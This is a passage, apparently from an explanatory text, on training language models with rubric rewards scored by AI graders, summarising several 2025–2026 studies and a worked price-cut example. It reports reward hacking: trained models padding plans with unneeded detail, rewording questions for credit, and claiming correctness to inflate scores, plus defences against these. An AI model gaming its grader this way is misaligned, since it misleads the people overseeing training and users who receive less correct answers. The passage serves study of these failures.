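Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used this method to train a model to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained was given only the goal. A copy of the original model graded the plans and was also given the criteria. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and being efficient, and counted the criterion as met only if it found no violations. The reward was the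 share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Usefulness overall | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely results | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
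| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts thought the trained model's plans were more useful but also less clear and less practical. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' judgment of "likely results" is another impression, and experts who rated AI research ideas highly before the ideas were tested had been too optimistic. The comparison took 225 hours of the experts' time, while carrying out all 200 plans at 103 hours each would have taken more than 20,000 hours.

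When Goel and colleagues continued training, the grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. By then the plans were acquiring unnecessary details, which the researchers suspect were inflating the grader's scores. The grader also rated the plans as more efficient over time, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

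Some criteria are too easy to satisfy. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge the criteria in Goel's machine-learning set, and found that 31 per cent could be inferred from the question alone. A plan could therefore earn credit by rewording the question. Some of these criteria are still reasonable, since a plan should respect the limits stated in the question, but meeting them may take little thought. Wang's team reduced the figure to 3.7 per cent by writing the questions from each paper's goal and background, and drawing the reference answers behind the criteria from its methods and experiments.

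The strongest evidence of a problem comes from medical and scientific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with either a weak or a strong AI grader. They then had three leading models check the criteria that the grader newly credited the trained model with meeting. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Typical grading mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a point the answer never made.

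A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. When the three leading models judged medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 86 per cent of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

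The rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight went to whether an answer included something, and less than 9 per cent to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. The judges were also AI models, and people might not have preferred the untrained model as strongly. Goel's experts did prefer the trained one, perhaps because of the word limit, the general guidelines and the decision to stop early.

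Other papers suggest ways to make rubrics harder to satisfy with empty answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could score highly by claiming to be correct. It therefore tells the grader to ignore such claims and to quote the passage that meets each criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) tests a rubric by having a model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. If that answer is vague or shallow, the rubric needs more work. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that rubric-based judgments generally became less accurate when the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Comparing alternative answers while writing the rubric reduced the problem.

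A rubric for the price cut could go wrong in the same way. The table shows grades for the two original answers on four equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Detailed plan | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a launch date | Yes | No |
| Forecasts the number of new customers | Yes | No |
| Discusses whether the cut will pay for itself | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the right conclusion about that | No | Yes |
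| **Score** | **75%** | **50%** |

The detailed plan scores higher even though its main conclusion is wrong. If the last criterion had three times the weight of each of the others, the cautious answer would score higher, by 67 per cent to 50. But a grader can apply that criterion only because the right conclusion can be calculated. For a plan to enter a new market, a grader could check whether the plan estimates demand and discusses competitors, but not whether its conclusion is right.
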